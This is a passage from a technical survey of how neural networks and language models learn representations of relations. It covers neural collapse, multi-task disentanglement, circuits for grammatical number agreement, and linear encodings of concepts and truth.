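Word frequency has a large effect that the simple theory leaves out. The vectors of the most frequent words settled first, and by the end of training only those of the 100 most common words had lost all trace of their random starting positions. Each occurrence of a rare word changes its vector more, but rare words occur too seldom for this to compensate. Frequent words are also often grammatical ones, such as "of", and Papadimitriou and Prince could not separate the effect of frequency from the effect of being a grammatical word.

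The overall match with grammar peaked within the first 20,000 training steps. After that, the word pairs that moved closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. A model can therefore learn the general pattern for singular and plural early and still take most of its training to bring a particular rare noun near its plural.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) examines the output vectors of language models. A model has one output vector for each token, and multiplies it by the final internal vector for the text to get that token's score. In three sizes of Pythia, the organisation of the output vectors changed most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. In OLMo-2-7B the change peaked at 1% to 3%, but the peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

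They also trained linear probes to recognise 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals. In the smallest Pythia model, typical accuracy rose from chance (0.50) to 0.87. All 35 categories were recognisable by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. This is much earlier than the 15% that Papadimitriou and Prince report, but a probe only needs some direction that separates a category from the rest, while a correlation of distances requires the category to affect the whole arrangement. Because the categories are all broad, these results don't show whether finer ones are learned later.

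When a relation seems to appear also depends on whether one tests the model's internal vectors or its answers. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe on the internal vectors could classify a sentence's subject as singular or plural almost perfectly by training step 512. At that point the model was still at chance when choosing between verbs such as "is" and "are". The output vectors did not yet turn the information about number into the right choice. Testing only the model's answers would therefore date the learning of number too late.

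The timing also depends partly on training settings. He and colleagues trained small models on the same text, with the same starting weights, and changed only the learning rate of the output vectors. Each fourfold increase halved the step at which the typical pattern in those vectors peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32, and the final losses were nearly the same. They ran each setting only once. Output vectors make up about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect may be smaller in large models.

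## What training on class labels does to relations between classes

Related words appear in similar contexts, so text contains evidence of their relations, but class labels may contain none. The label "car" on a photograph doesn't show that cars resemble trucks more than they resemble dogs. Some networks trained on labels still arrange their classes by similarity, while others end up with all classes equally far apart.

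Whether labels capture a relation between classes depends on how they divide up the information. In a dataset of red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, separate labels for colour and shape give a red square and a red circle a label in common. If each combination has its own one-hot label instead, "red square" is as far from "red circle" as from "blue circle", so the labels don't record that the two red objects share a colour.

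### Many labels that depend on the same hidden variables

*Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) studies networks that learn many labels at once. Each item in the artificial data had five hidden variables, which are properties that affect the input but that the network never receives directly. For a fruit, these might include ripeness and size. One network scrambled the five numbers into an input with nearly 200 dimensions, with only about 4% of units active for any one item. A second network learned several yes-or-no tasks from these inputs. Each task divided the space of hidden variables with a flat boundary at a random angle, so the right answer depended on a weighted sum of the variables.

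The researchers tested the trained network by training a linear classifier on the layer just before the output to make a new, random distinction. The classifier learned from items in one half of the space and was tested on items in the other half. After the network had learned eight tasks, the classifier was right more than 90% of the time. After nine tasks, a linear regression tested in the same way predicted the value of a hidden variable with an r² above 0.8. This is surprising because the labels showed only which side of a boundary an item was on, not how far it was from the boundary.

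Fifteen tasks give fifteen answers per item, but the answers all depend on the same five hidden variables, so they vary mainly along five directions. Gradient descent strengthens the part of the representation that produces the answers, and that part has about as many dimensions as there are tasks or hidden variables, whichever is smaller. With only one task, the items end up along a single line and most other information disappears.

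The tasks have to depend on the variables in a simple way. Johnston and Fusi also divided the space into a grid of boxes and randomly assigned "yes" or "no" to each box. The answer to one such task poorly predicts the answer to another, so fifteen tasks need about fifteen dimensions, and the network did not recover the hidden variables. But when it learned 45 grid tasks alongside fifteen tasks with flat boundaries, most of the structure remained. Real collections of labels are probably mixtures of this kind.

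Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, proved that the representation must contain the hidden variables if there are at least as many tasks as variables and the boundaries face in enough different directions to cover the whole space. The proof also assumes that the observations are noisy, the output function is roughly sigmoid, and the network gives the correct probability for every answer.

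Noise makes the best answer a probability that depends on the item's distance from the boundary, whereas without noise it would always be 0 or 1. For example, if the uncertainty about an item's position has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the correct probability that variable x is above zero is 0.84, the best estimate of x is 0.1, one standard deviation above the boundary. If the probability for variable y is 0.98, the best estimate of y is about 0.2. Enough such probabilities determine the item's position. A sigmoid closely resembles the curve that turns distances into probabilities, so a linear probe can read the position from the representation. When random tasks far outnumber the variables, the directions for different variables also become perpendicular.

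The proof applies to any system that answers optimally, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. In experiments, recurrent networks and small transformers learned such representations. Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein extended the result to categorical variables in *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026). They used a layer in which only the strongest unit of each group stays active. In an optimal network of this kind, each unit stands for exactly one category. With five variables and 30 tasks, though, only three of five training runs solved the tasks perfectly.

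### How parallel the offsets become

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied a network that learns about objects with two attributes, shape and colour. They measured the parallelism of shape in its representations by comparing the offset from red circles to red squares with the offset from blue circles to blue squares.

Let s be +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. The average representation of each kind of object is then

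u = g_0 + s g_S + c g_C + s c g_SC

The last term is an interaction between shape and colour, like the royalty-times-gender term in word vectors fitted to raw ratios. If the four directions are perpendicular, the shape offset is 2(g_S + g_SC) for red objects and 2(g_S − g_SC) for blue ones. Their cosine similarity is

parallelism = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = |g_SC|² / |g_S|²

Yang and colleagues regard the interaction as noise, so ν is a noise ratio. The inputs and the training targets each have a noise ratio too. For a linear network with one hidden layer, the final parallelism is

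(1 − r) / (1 + r), where r = √(ν_input × ν_target)

If the noise ratio is 0.5 for the inputs and 0.02 for the targets, r is 0.1 and the parallelism is 0.82 after training. The inputs have a parallelism of only 0.33, so training on these targets makes the shape offsets much more alike.

The square root comes from the last stage of training. At that stage, a mode's strength λ in the representation grows at a rate proportional to

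(its strength in the inputs × its strength in the targets) / λ

The solution grows with the square root of the product of the two strengths and of time. Dividing the interaction result by the shape result cancels the time and leaves r.

Early in training, growth is instead proportional to λ, so the stronger mode pulls ahead exponentially, as in the order of learning described above. If shape is stronger than the interaction, parallelism rises above its final value and later falls back. Smaller initial weights make this lead last longer and bring the peak closer to 1. With very small initial weights, parallelism can stay near 1 for so long that it looks permanent, even if it would eventually settle at 0.82.

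The targets have more influence in deeper networks. With L hidden layers, r becomes ν_input^(1/(L+1)) × ν_target^(L/(L+1)). The table shows r for inputs with a noise ratio of 0.5 and three kinds of label.

| Labels | Noise ratio of the targets | Final parallelism, one hidden layer | Final parallelism, four hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate labels for shape and colour | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus a weak label for the interaction | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
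| A one-hot label for each combination | 1 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

One-hot labels have a noise ratio of 1 because they separate red squares and blue circles from the other two classes as strongly as they separate squares from circles. Training on these labels makes the shape offsets less parallel than they were in the inputs, and the effect grows with more layers.

Parallelism determines how well a distinction carries over from one context to another. Suppose a linear probe learns to tell red squares from red circles and then classifies blue ones, with its threshold moved to the midpoint between the two blue classes. If the scores are roughly normal, the error rate is about Φ(−αd/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, α the parallelism, d the distance between the two blue classes and σ the spread of the scores. When d is 4σ, the error rate is 2% at a parallelism of 1, 5% at 0.82 and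 37% at 0.17.

The derivation assumes that the output layer is always optimal for the current representation and that the data are symmetric in the two attributes. Yang and colleagues also trained small image networks on pictures of coloured three-dimensional shapes, a setting that violates these assumptions. Smaller initial weights still gave a higher peak, and deeper networks still reached a higher final value, which supports the predicted directions of the effects but not the exact numbers.

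The choice of nonlinearity also affects parallelism. In very wide networks, two common types, a smooth S-curve and ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), provably never increase parallelism that is positive to begin with. In Gemma 4 E2B, a recent language model from Google, replacing one nonlinearity with a plain copy of its input raised the parallelism of all 18 translation relations tested, such as English to Spanish. Linear probes improved by only about one percentage point.

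Networks with the S-curve otherwise behave much like linear ones, but with ReLU the result depends more on the inputs. In a linear network, separate labels for shape and colour always produce a parallelism of 1. In the balanced case that Yang and colleagues solved, a ReLU network reaches 1 only if the interaction between shape and colour is no stronger in the inputs than shape is. If the interaction is far stronger, parallelism approaches −1, which means the shape offsets for red and blue objects point in nearly opposite directions.

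### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained image classifiers with one-hot labels for 300 to 350 passes through the data, continuing long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. The loss can still fall then, because the probabilities of the correct classes can keep rising towards 1. The experiments covered three network architectures and seven standard datasets, with equal numbers of images in each class.

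In this late phase, the last hidden layer approached a highly regular arrangement, which the researchers named neural collapse. In this arrangement, a single point represents all the images in a class. The points for different classes are equally far from their common centre, and the angle between any two of them, measured from that centre, is the same. Each class's output vector lines up with its point, so the network in effect chooses the class whose point is nearest.

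For C classes, the cosine of the angle is −1/(C − 1), or −0.11 for ten classes. It follows from the fact that C vectors of length 1 add up to zero when measured from their centre. The squared length of their sum is then

0 = C + C(C − 1) cos θ

Abrahao (2026) points out in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that the average cosine has this value whenever the vectors are centred and equally long, even if their arrangement preserves the similarities between classes. Evidence of collapse therefore has to show that the individual angles are the same. Papyan and colleagues measured these angles and found that they became increasingly similar.

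In the collapsed state, the representations of cars are exactly as far from those of trucks as from those of dogs. This happens because the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of a wrong class equals the probability that the network gives that class. If a picture of a car gets a probability of 0.01 for "truck" and 0.0001 for "dog", gradient descent lowers the score for "truck" a hundred times as strongly as the score for "dog". The difference between the two scores shrinks as training continues, and nothing in the loss rewards keeping similar classes close together.

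Collapse also removes parallel offsets. With a separate one-hot label for each of the four coloured shapes, the dot product of the two shape offsets is

(red square − red circle) · (blue square − blue circle)

Multiplying this out gives four products between different classes, two with a plus sign and two with a minus sign. After collapse all four are equal, so the total is zero and the offsets are perpendicular.

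These results have limits. If some classes have more examples than others, the final arrangement depends on the class sizes. Papyan and colleagues also trained without data augmentation or dropout, which randomly disables units during training. The collapse occurs on the training images, but *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that it can fail to occur on new images, and that in some settings more collapse goes with worse results on new data and new tasks.

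### Structure that appears early and fades

Neural collapse seems hard to reconcile with language models. A long stretch of text hardly ever occurs twice, so training nearly always pairs it with one next word, which amounts to a one-hot label. Yet language models clearly represent similarities between texts. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) investigated this puzzle in *Structure Before Collapse*, using small transformers and artificial languages.

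The simplest language had 800 examples and eight labels, one for each combination of two colours and four shapes. Each example consisted of a unique number, a shade such as "dark red" and a variant such as "small circle". For an example with that shade and variant, the model had to predict the label "red circle". The inputs never contained the general categories "red" and "circle". The researchers compared the similarities between the model's representations with two reference tables. One listed how many attributes each pair of examples shared, and the other listed only whether the pair had the same label.

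Early in training, the representations closely matched the attributes that classes shared. After 30 passes through the data, red circles were represented near both red squares and blue circles. In some models, the correlation with the table of shared attributes peaked close to 1. It then fell, and by 10,000 passes the arrangement had moved towards neural collapse. The largest models showed both stages most clearly, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the early structure.

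The structure must come from the inputs, since the labels are all equally far apart. Zhao and colleagues reproduced the effect in a much simpler model, which adds the vectors for the three parts of an example and scales the sum to length 1. If the six shades are equally common, each occurs in about 133 examples, but each number occurs only once. The vectors for shades and shape variants therefore change much faster than those for the numbers. Adding a colour vector to a shape vector gives almost the same shape offset for both colours.

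This arrangement can't be the end state of the simplified model. Sums of two colour vectors and four shape vectors span at most five dimensions, while eight equally distant points need seven. The vectors for the unique numbers have to supply the remaining dimensions, and only one example in 800 corrects each of them. Zhao and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the first step of gradient descent moves the representations towards the shared attributes. They also proved that the representations have collapsed if training reaches the lowest possible loss. Without the scaling to length 1, the structure based on shared attributes remains.

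The law of Yang and colleagues implies something similar for linear networks. Suppose the inputs have a noise ratio of 0.5, the labels are one-hot, and shape and the interaction start tiny and equally strong. While both remain tiny, shape grows 10,000-fold in the time that the interaction grows 100-fold. The noise ratio of the representation falls to 0.01, which raises parallelism from 0 to 0.98. Much later, the interaction catches up and parallelism drops to 0.17.

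This is consistent with neural collapse, which describes the end of training. Most theories of collapse treat each example's representation as a free variable instead of computing it from the input, so they can't predict an early phase in which the inputs matter. Structure is also lost mostly in the last layers, and Zhao and colleagues found that similarities can remain visible in earlier ones.

The result held, with some differences, in two languages with a simple grammar. In the one with nested phrases, the structure based on shared categories appeared later and never vanished completely. It lasted best in the narrowest models, whose representations had 8 or 16 dimensions. Having few dimensions may therefore help preserve relations, though it isn't needed to produce them.

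### What the probabilities of wrong answers reveal

A classifier also gives every wrong class a probability, usually a tiny one. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) observed that these probabilities contain a lot of information about similarity. A classifier is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. Two images of a handwritten 2 have the same one-hot label, but a classifier might give one a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and give the other the reverse.

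To make use of this information, Hinton and colleagues divided all the classifier's scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If only the digits 2, 3 and 7 are considered, a temperature of 20 changes the probabilities for the 2 that looks like a 3 from almost exactly 1 to 0.54 for "2", from 10⁻⁶ to 0.27 for "3", and from 10⁻⁹ to 0.19 for "7". They then trained a smaller network to reproduce these softer probabilities. The smaller network made 74 errors on the test images, compared with 146 for a similar network trained on the labels alone and 67 for the large network.

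The researchers also removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. The network could still learn about 3s from the other digits, because the large network's probabilities indicated which of them looked somewhat like a 3. At first it misclassified 133 of the 1,010 3s in the test set, mostly because its bias toward the answer "3", a single number, was too low. After the researchers raised the bias, the network classified 98.6% of the 3s correctly. They chose the correction using the test images, so this figure is somewhat optimistic, but a single number can't encode what a 3 looks like.

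These probabilities also indicate how far a network is from collapse. In a fully collapsed network, every wrong class gets the same score on a training image, so "garbage truck" would be no more likely than "carrot". The large network in this experiment was trained with dropout and randomly shifted images, neither of which Papyan and colleagues used. This may partly explain why its probabilities for wrong classes remained so informative.

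### Why large language models may never collapse

Language models usually see most of their training text only once or a few times. The small transformers in the colour-and-shape experiment needed thousands of passes through the same 800 examples to approach collapse. A large language model may finish training in the early phase, although Zhao and colleagues did not test training on fresh data. Short contexts also recur with different next words, so their labels are not really one-hot.

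Abrahao offers another reason, which would hold even with unlimited training. Suppose "is" and "are" form a category and the context determines which is right. If the representations of all contexts in this category collapsed to one point, the model would have to give "is" the same probability after "the dog" as after "the dogs", so it needs different representations to give different probabilities.

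For a category of two words, Abrahao proves a lower limit on the spread D of the representations around their average:

D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²

Here q is the average probability of one of the two words in the category, R is the distance between their output vectors, and I measures how much the context reveals about which word is chosen. If "is" has a probability of 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half, q is 0.5 and I is 0.37. With R = 1, the spread must be at least 1.47. The corresponding limit on the scores held for all 286 pairs of words tested in four models, but the typical variance was 21 times the minimum. The argument therefore rules out complete collapse but doesn't predict how much spread a model will have. For larger categories, the limit is still a conjecture.

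Abrahao measured 14 language models and found them far from collapse. The analysis grouped contexts by the next word, and grouped those words into ten categories. In 13 of the models, differences between contexts with the same next word made up 79% to 91% of the variance, while differences between the ten categories made up only 4% to 12%. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 69% and 28%.

During the training of Pythia models, the share of the broad categories peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps and fell to between 5% and 7% by the middle of training. In four of six model sizes, it then rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. Only the early rise and fall resemble the results for artificial languages. OLMo-2 models followed a broadly similar course. This evidence is weakened by the way Abrahao found the categories, which was by clustering the representations. Clustering random points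 with the same overall spread produced nearly as much separation, so some of the apparent category structure may not reflect relations between words.

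## How next-word prediction makes language models encode number and other relations

Word2vec gives "keys" the same vector in every sentence, whereas a language model computes new vectors that depend on the preceding text. The language model predicts the next word from the final vector at the last position, called the context vector.

A context vector can represent information that no single word's vector contains. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are" because the subject, "keys", is plural. Suppose "is" and "are" are the only candidates. A model that ignores number gives each a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.69. If the model gives "are" 0.95, the loss is 0.05. If it goes by the nearest noun, "cabinet", and gives "are" only 0.05, the loss is 3.0. So the loss falls only if the context vector after "cabinet" encodes that "keys" is plural, even though number is not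 part of the training objective.

### Early evidence from recurrent networks

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, doubted that this incentive was strong enough. They tested LSTMs, recurrent networks whose memory cells can hold a value over many words, on about 1.2 million Wikipedia sentences. A network trained to predict whether the upcoming verb was singular or plural was wrong 0.83% of the time. A network of the same size, trained only to predict the next word, gave the wrong verb form a higher probability than the right one 6.78% of the time.

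Most of these sentences were easy. A network that saw only the common nouns before the verb made errors on just 4.2% of them. The hard cases have a noun of the opposite number between subject and verb, like "cabinet" in the example. In a sample of sentences with one such noun, the small language model was wrong 32.6% of the time, and a far larger one from Google 28.5%. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not enough for a network to learn agreement.

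In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained recurrent language models on Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. The models reliably predicted number agreement over long distances, even in nonsense sentences where meaning could not help. In Italian, their accuracy was close to that of people.

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, then set each of the English model's 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured the effect on agreement. Two units had unusually large effects. Zeroing unit 776 impaired agreement only with plural subjects, reducing accuracy on sentences such as "The boys near the car greet" from 92% to 48%. Zeroing unit 988 impaired agreement only with singular subjects, reducing accuracy on sentences such as "The boy near the cars greets"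 from 87% to 54%.

An LSTM updates each memory cell by the rule

new value = f × old value + i × proposed value

where f and i lie between 0 and 1. To remember the subject's number, the cell has to store it at the subject and then keep f near 1 and i near 0 until the verb. The two number units did roughly this. The signal came partly from unit 1150, which stayed active from the subject to its verb, even across a relative clause with a verb of its own. Its connections to the number units were strong, and pushed f up and i down.

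The network also had ten units that recorded the number of the latest noun. These were enough to choose the right verb form in "The boy greets", where removing either long-range unit did no harm. A network can therefore hold the same information in several places, in forms that are useful over different distances.

### Agreement in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use attention heads instead of memory cells of this kind. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410M.

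A pair of sentences counted as correct only if the model chose "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". At training step 512, every model scored below 2% because all of them tended to choose singular verbs regardless of the subject. The small models' median accuracy was 96.9% by step 2,000 of 143,000, but had fallen to 91.7% by the end of training.

The internal mechanism kept changing after the models had learned the task. In Pythia-1B, two attention heads in the last layer carried most of the information about grammatical number at first, but by training step 18,000 a head two layers earlier had become the most important. The count of neurons needed at the subject also tended to fall, though not steadily.

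In the fully trained Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues isolated a small part of the network that accounts for most of the effect. Ten neurons at the subject strengthen the signal for number, one attention head copies it to the last position, and eight neurons there adjust the scores of the verbs. Replacing these components' values with those from the sentence whose subject had the opposite number shifted the preference between the verbs 83% as far as changing the subject itself did. The head's output has 256 dimensions, but a single direction accounted for nearly all of its effect on agreement.

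This account describes one model and one English construction in detail. The researchers chose some of the neurons by hand, and they don't regard the result as the complete mechanism because another head and neurons at the preposition also carry some of the signal. But the same components accounted for most of the effect in sentences from Wikipedia.

The ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns, but hardly more to singular nouns than to words that aren't nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found a similar asymmetry in Pythia-70M. Removing features for "plural" made the model produce singular verbs, while removing those for "singular" had less effect, and results were similar in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. These models seem to mark the plural and treat the singular as the default, unlike the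 older LSTM, which had a unit for each. The offset between singular and plural is constant whether they are encoded as 0 and 1 or as −1 and +1.

A single direction for number also appears in larger models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examined six models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. When a form of "be" was likely to come next in generated text, reversing the model's internal vector along one axis made the verb take the wrong number.

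In ordinary English, other words often reveal a noun's number, as "these" does in "these keys". *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) removed such clues by training a two-layer toy transformer on sentences from a fixed template. The network was right more than 99% of the time with up to three distracting nouns. In three of four training runs, blocking only the second-layer attention link from the subject to the verb reduced accuracy to about 50%, which is chance. In the fourth run, the first-layer link had to be blocked too.

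### Why the encoding tends to be linear

A network could in principle store number in a very complicated form. The output layer makes a simple form likely. If h is the context vector and u_w the output vector for word w, the softmax function turns the scores h · u_w into probabilities:

P(w) = e^(h · u_w) / (sum of e^(h · u_v) over all words v)

Dividing the probability of "are" by that of "is" removes the sum, which is the same for both. Taking the logarithm then gives

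log [P(are) / P(is)] = h · (u_are − u_is)

The relative probability of the two verbs therefore depends only on the dot product of the context vector h with u_are − u_is. If "are" should be 19 times as likely as "is" after a plural subject, this product has to be ln 19 = 2.94. If the odds are reversed after a singular subject, it has to be −2.94. However complex the earlier layers are, a weighted sum of the numbers in h must therefore separate singular from plural when the model predicts the verb.

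Gradient descent also brings the directions for different verbs together. If the right word is "are" and "is" is the only serious rival, one step moves h by an amount proportional to

P(is) (u_are − u_is)

The same step moves u_are towards h and u_is away from it. Over many examples, u_are − u_is grows along the difference between the vectors for plural and singular contexts. The offsets from "was" to "were" and from "has" to "have" grow along much the same difference, because these verbs follow similar subjects. The vectors for plural contexts in turn move along all of these offsets.

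The formula strictly applies only to the last layer, and it allows each pair of verbs to have its own direction. So it explains why each distinction is linear, but not why many pairs of words would share one direction.

### Hidden concepts behind the next word

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives such an argument for a simplified language model. The model has a set of hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and feminine. Each combination of concepts has its own word, so the word for royal and feminine is "queen". A context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender.

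Training chooses a vector f for each context and a vector g for each word, and the softmax of their products gives the probabilities. Suppose that the odds of feminine against masculine are the same in every context that leaves gender open, and for every pair of words that differ only in gender. Then, for each of those contexts,

f · (g_queen − g_king) = log [P(feminine) / P(masculine)] = f · (g_woman − g_man)

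By the same argument as for constant ratios in word2vec, the two offsets are therefore equal within the space that those context vectors span.

Independent concepts satisfy the condition, but Jiang and colleagues consider it too strict for language in general. The odds would have to match even for "man" and "woman" after "The ruler of a kingdom is a", where neither word fits. The argument also doesn't cover contexts that determine gender. After "She is a", the correct probability of "king" in this model is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

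The second part of the theory deals with those contexts. Let f_1 be the vector for a context that says only "feminine", f_0 the vector for one that says only "masculine", and Δ the offset between two words that differ only in gender. A simplified loss for this pair of words is

e^(−Δ · f_1) + e^(Δ · f_0)

The loss never reaches zero, so Δ keeps growing, and its direction approaches the one that best separates f_1 from f_0. That direction depends only on the contexts, so the offsets for royals and commoners both converge to that direction.

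A small example shows how strong the effect is. Suppose f_1 = (2, 1) and f_0 = (−2, 1), and the two offsets start in opposite directions, at (0, 1) and (0, −1). With very small steps of gradient descent, the first coordinate of each offset grows while the second shrinks toward zero. When the offsets reach about (4, 0.16) and (4, −0.16), their cosine similarity has risen from −1 to 0.997.

Jiang and colleagues proved this for fixed context vectors. They also proved that if training changes both the word vectors and the context vectors, and the vectors start at right angles to each other and equal in length, the offset between words lines up with the offset between contexts. The proofs cover only this part of the next-word task, with context vectors that training can set freely.

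Each combination of concepts has its own word, much as each has its own one-hot label in an image classifier, where such labels make offsets perpendicular. Next-word prediction differs because many contexts fix only one or two concepts. If a context indicates only that the next word is feminine, the model must score "queen" above "king" and "woman" above "man", so it is also trained on gender as a separate distinction.

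In simulations with three to seven concepts, offsets for the same concept had average cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.997, and offsets for different concepts were nearly perpendicular. The concepts depended on each other in random ways, so the condition of equal odds did not generally hold. Offsets for the same concept aligned anyway, which suggests that the effect of gradient descent matters in practice.

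The researchers then looked for the same pattern in LLaMA-2-7B, a model trained on real text. They took matching passages from translated books in two languages, such as French and Spanish, and averaged the offsets between their context vectors. They compared these averages with the average offsets between output vectors for 27 concepts. As the theory predicts, the French–Spanish offset was more similar to the offset for matching concepts than to those for unrelated ones. The similarities were much weaker than in the simulations, though, so the toy model captures only part of what happens in a real model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a concept such as language may take up more than one dimension.

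### Contexts with the same possible next words

Zhao and Thrampoulidis explain why plural contexts group together in terms of which words can follow them. If a word never follows a given context in the training data, lowering its score always reduces the loss, so training lowers the score without limit. The differences between the scores of words that do follow the context settle at finite values, which depend on how common each word is. After very long training, the part of the vectors that grows without limit dominates their direction. Their arrangement then depends on which words can follow each context, and hardly at all on how often they do.

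Suppose that "The keys to the cabinet" and "The dogs near the house" can both continue with "are" or "have", and that two singular contexts can both continue with "is" or "has". In the table of possible next words, after subtracting each context's average, the rows are:

| Context | is | has | are | have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| The dog near the house | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
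| The keys to the cabinet | −½ | −½ | ½ | ½ |
| The dogs near the house | −½ | −½ | ½ | ½ |

The table has only one mode, which separates singular from plural. In the theory, the two plural contexts get identical vectors, and the singular contexts get the opposite vector.

The explanation works less well for long contexts, most of which occur only once in real text. If each of the four contexts occurred only once and had a different next word, their vectors would all be equally far apart, as in neural collapse. The theory leaves out that a real model has to compute a context's vector from the words it contains. Contexts containing "keys" and "dogs" probably get similar vectors largely because the vectors for those two words are similar.

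A category may correspond to a combination of modes rather than a single one. Zhao and Thrampoulidis could identify mammals in their toy data about plants and animals by combining the signs of two modes, and cats by combining three. Number in real text may also be a mixture of several modes.

### A direction for truth

Grammatical number affects the form of a verb a few words later. Other hidden properties of a text can affect what comes a sentence or a page later, and inferring them may lower the loss in the same way. Several studies have found a direction in language models' representations that separates true from false statements on many subjects. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that this direction arises because false statements tend to occur together. If a page has just claimed that the moon landing was a hoax,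 its next claim is more likely to be false too.

As evidence, they used news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as certainly true, certainly false or uncertain. Excluding the uncertain events, about 2.1% were false. Two events from the same article were both false in 0.09% of cases, about twice the rate expected by chance. This support is indirect, because the "false" labels mark events reported as not having happened, rather than false claims by the writer.

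To study the mechanism, the researchers built an artificial language. Each text names a subject and an answer, then a second subject and a second answer, for example "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". With probability ρ both answers are right, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the right answers can predict the second one better if it also registers whether the first was right. With a very large number of possible answers, this lowers the loss on the second answer by

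−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log (1 − ρ)

The gain is greatest (0.69) when half of the texts are true. It falls to 0.056 when 99% are true, but transformers trained on such data still developed a direction for truth.

The simplest network in the study has one layer with fixed word vectors at right angles to each other. After training, "France" adds the vector for its capital and subtracts its own. "Paris" adds the vector for its country and subtracts its own. For a true statement, the sum is

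(Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0

For "France, Rome", it is

(Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome)

Nothing cancels here, so with vectors of length 1 the remainder has length 2. The network then applies standard layer normalisation, which scales each vector to a fixed length. After a false statement, the remainder takes up part of that length, so the rest of the vector shrinks. This makes the scores for the second answer less extreme, and the network assigns a lower probability to that answer being the right one.

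The remainder differs between false statements, but it always shrinks the parts that the vectors have in common. A linear probe can detect this shrinkage. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a flat boundary can separate true from false statements at the position of the first answer in this network, but only with normalisation. During training, the network memorised the answers quickly, and the direction for truth appeared later.

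In this toy model, a statement counts as true if it agrees with the most common answer in training, so a popular myth could count as true. Prediction alone can produce a direction for truth in a very small network, but large models may compute theirs in another way. Still, the researchers found that false statements at the start of a text influence the later predictions of pretrained models, which fits their explanation.

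### The effect of frequency

If linear encodings come from the training text, they should be better for relations that appear there more often. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested this on factual relations, such as that between a country and its largest city or a musician and an instrument. The tests used the OLMo models, whose training text is public, and GPT-J, an older open model.

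For each relation, they approximated the model's whole computation, from the subject's vector s in a middle layer to the final vector o that predicts the answer, by

o ≈ Ws + b

W is a table of weights and b is a fixed vector, both estimated from eight examples. A constant offset is the special case in which W leaves s unchanged. The researchers tested the formula by using it to edit one subject's vector so that the model would give the answer for another subject. For example, they might edit the vector for Miles Davis so that the model outputs "guitar" as his instrument. The score is the share of edits that work.

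The score correlated more strongly with how often the subject and the answer occurred together in the training text (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Relations scored above 0.9 on average once their pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. How early in training they reached that number made little difference. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish this.

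The link between linearity and frequency is strong enough that linearity can help predict frequency. A statistical model estimated how often an answer appeared in OLMo's training text, using measures of how linear the relation was and the language model's probabilities for the answers. About 70% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. Without the measures of linearity, it did only slightly better than guessing the average.

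These results fit the deletion experiments with word2vec, in which removing the sentences that contained both words of a pair harmed the relation for capitals much more than for family words. Merullo and colleagues studied only factual relations, so their thresholds may not apply to gender or number. Their evidence is also correlational, because they did not change the training text.

A model can know facts that it doesn't encode in this linear form. OLMo-7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples in the prompt, but only 44% of the edits worked. The stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average in the training data. How the model recalls these facts is still unclear.

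### Analogies between whole sequences

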